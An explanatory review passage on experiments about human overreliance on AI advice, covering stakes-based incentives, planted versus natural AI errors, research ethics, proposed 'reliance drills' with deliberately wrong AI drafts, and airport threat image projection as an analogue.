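A crowd worker who copies a wrong answer loses a few cents at most. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tried to make mistakes matter more. Online participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, which was wrong about half the time. Some participants had a fixed payment. Others were told they would lose part of a bonus for each mistake, $0.80 out of $2 on the high-stakes half of the reviews and $0.10 out of $1 on the rest.

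The results are weaker than the abstract's claim that people used the advice more appropriately when the stakes were high and rejected wrong advice more often than when the stakes were low. In the first experiment, with 85 people, RAIR, which measures willingness to take correct advice, was higher on high-stakes reviews than with fixed pay, but the effect size was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). RSR, which measures resistance to wrong advice, was no better on high-stakes reviews than with fixed pay. High stakes seemed to protect people only in comparison with the low-stakes reviews, on which people resisted wrong advice less than the fixed-pay group did.

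In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction. The gain in RAIR was no longer reliable, and people again resisted wrong advice less on low-stakes reviews than they did with fixed pay.

This experiment was a poor test of whether high stakes make people check. Participants judged 48% to 49% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, so they had almost no knowledge they could use to check the AI. The penalty was also weak, because three mistakes used up the whole high-stakes bonus and someone who is right half the time makes about four mistakes in eight reviews.

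Bonuses had mixed results in the other experiments, and none came close to what a doctor risks with a wrong diagnosis. The radiologists in Evans's study believed the stakes in the clinic were real, yet they missed more cancers there than in the laboratory. Caring about the outcome evidently does not guarantee that people will notice a rare problem.

High-stakes decisions often also have to be made quickly, as in an emergency department, and stakes and time pressure may have opposite effects on reliance. *The give-up reflex*, an online article about AI and persistence, mentions a 2026 experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues in which 40 people relied on AI 43% more under time pressure. Shaw and Nave, with a much larger group, found that a time limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often.

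### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, as Dong's large scoring errors may have been. They may also be harder to catch, because whoever writes them wants them to be convincing, while a model that makes an unintended error may contradict itself when questioned, as GPT-3.5 did with some of Recchia's participants.

People have often followed wrong AI advice both when researchers planted the errors and when the AI made them itself, so planting cannot fully explain overreliance. But the two kinds of experiment used different tasks and participants, so comparing how often people followed wrong advice in each would not show how much planting matters.

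Directly comparing natural and deliberate errors would require one of each for the same question. Researchers could run a model many times on questions it sometimes gets wrong and keep its mistakes, then tell the same model to argue for a wrong answer to each of those questions. They could randomly assign people to see one version or the other. Any difference in how often people followed the two would be due to how the error was produced.

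Airport security has a similar problem. Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample of these images for visual flaws. Some of the images look unrealistic because the picture has flaws or the scenario is implausible. A screener who learns to spot the flaws could score well on the test and still miss a real bomb.

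### Deception and harm

Most of these experiments depend on some deception, because people who know that errors are planted will look for them. The deception is usually mild: Dratsch's radiologists believed that an AI had produced the suggestions, and Haduong and Smith in the end paid everyone the same $5 bonus, whatever their answers. False advice does more harm when it concerns something people will use later. A medical student who accepts a smooth but false explanation of why a narrowed valve splits the heart sound may remember it on the ward, so researchers need to tell participants afterwards which advice was false and why.

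Planting errors in live work can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. Evans and colleagues avoided this by inserting extra cases instead of altering real ones. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study and an ethics board had approved it, but they did not know which scans were tests. Each test scan had a fictitious name and number, and the researchers kept its results out of the official records. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a test scan before then.

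The same approach would work for AI advice. A hospital could add an invented patient with a wrong AI recommendation to a doctor's list, and nobody would be harmed if the doctor accepted it. Changing the AI's advice about a real patient is much riskier, because someone has to catch the mistake before it reaches the patient.

### Reliance drills

In a 2024 workshop paper, Hunter and colleagues propose that employers regularly test their staff with deliberately wrong AI advice, which they call reliance drills. They suggest that insurers might charge less to organisations that run drills. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the designers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to rely on them too much.

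The main example is a drill for doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The AI would put a small but important medical error in about one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tried to send one of these drafts, the system would block it and warn the doctor. Doctors who failed repeatedly could be sent on a course on checking AI output, and if many doctors failed, the organisation might change how it used the AI or remove it.

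At that rate, drills provide very little information about any one doctor. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would face one drill every 20 working days, or about a dozen a year. Even a careful doctor who catches 80% of such errors would have a 93% chance of missing at least one of the 12. Managers would learn more by pooling results across a department. More frequent drills would give better data on individuals, but staff would also learn to expect them.

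Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could do harm even if no error reaches a patient. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. Some might avoid the drills by using an AI that their employer does not monitor. The researchers want organisations to watch for these effects and to explain after each drill that the AI is neither always wrong nor always right. Employees are also less free to withdraw than volunteers, who can leave an experiment without risking their jobs.

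The paper suggests testing the drills in a trial with at least 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. If the third group followed bad advice less often than the second but scored lower overall, the drills would have made them too sceptical of the AI. Searches found no published pilot or follow-up, though organisations may have run drills without reporting them.

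A workplace drill could measure how people treat advice on an ordinary day, when they are behind with their work and do not think anyone is testing them. Repeated drills over several months could also show whether the same people check less as they get used to the AI. But a drill does not show how they would have done without the AI, which Hunter's definition of overreliance requires. An organisation could estimate this by giving some staff the same invented cases with no advice.

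### False threats at airports

Threat image projection applies a similar idea on a large scale. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require it. Screeners who spot a projected weapon immediately learn from the system that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

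The system measures how often a particular screener finds a rare threat during real shifts over months or years, which a laboratory cannot do. The public cannot learn much from the results, because the performance data are classified. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging.

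The tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In Becker's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens with known targets and gave feedback on them, the students found more Ts on the ordinary screens, with no increase in false alarms. Frequent drills may therefore make an organisation's staff more careful, so its results may not show how careful people are elsewhere.

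When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra screens and showed little sign of improvement on a letter that never appeared there. If the same is true of AI advice, drills that always contain a wrong dose may make nurses better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a missed allergy. Becker's letters were much simpler than real threats, and a varied set of tests might have broader effects.

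Threat image projection measures whether people find a weapon, with or without advice from a machine, so it is not yet a test of overreliance. Airports that use AI to pick out suspicious bags could make it one by projecting the same weapon into two similar bags, having the AI mark one as safe and give no advice on the other, and comparing how often screeners find the weapon in each.
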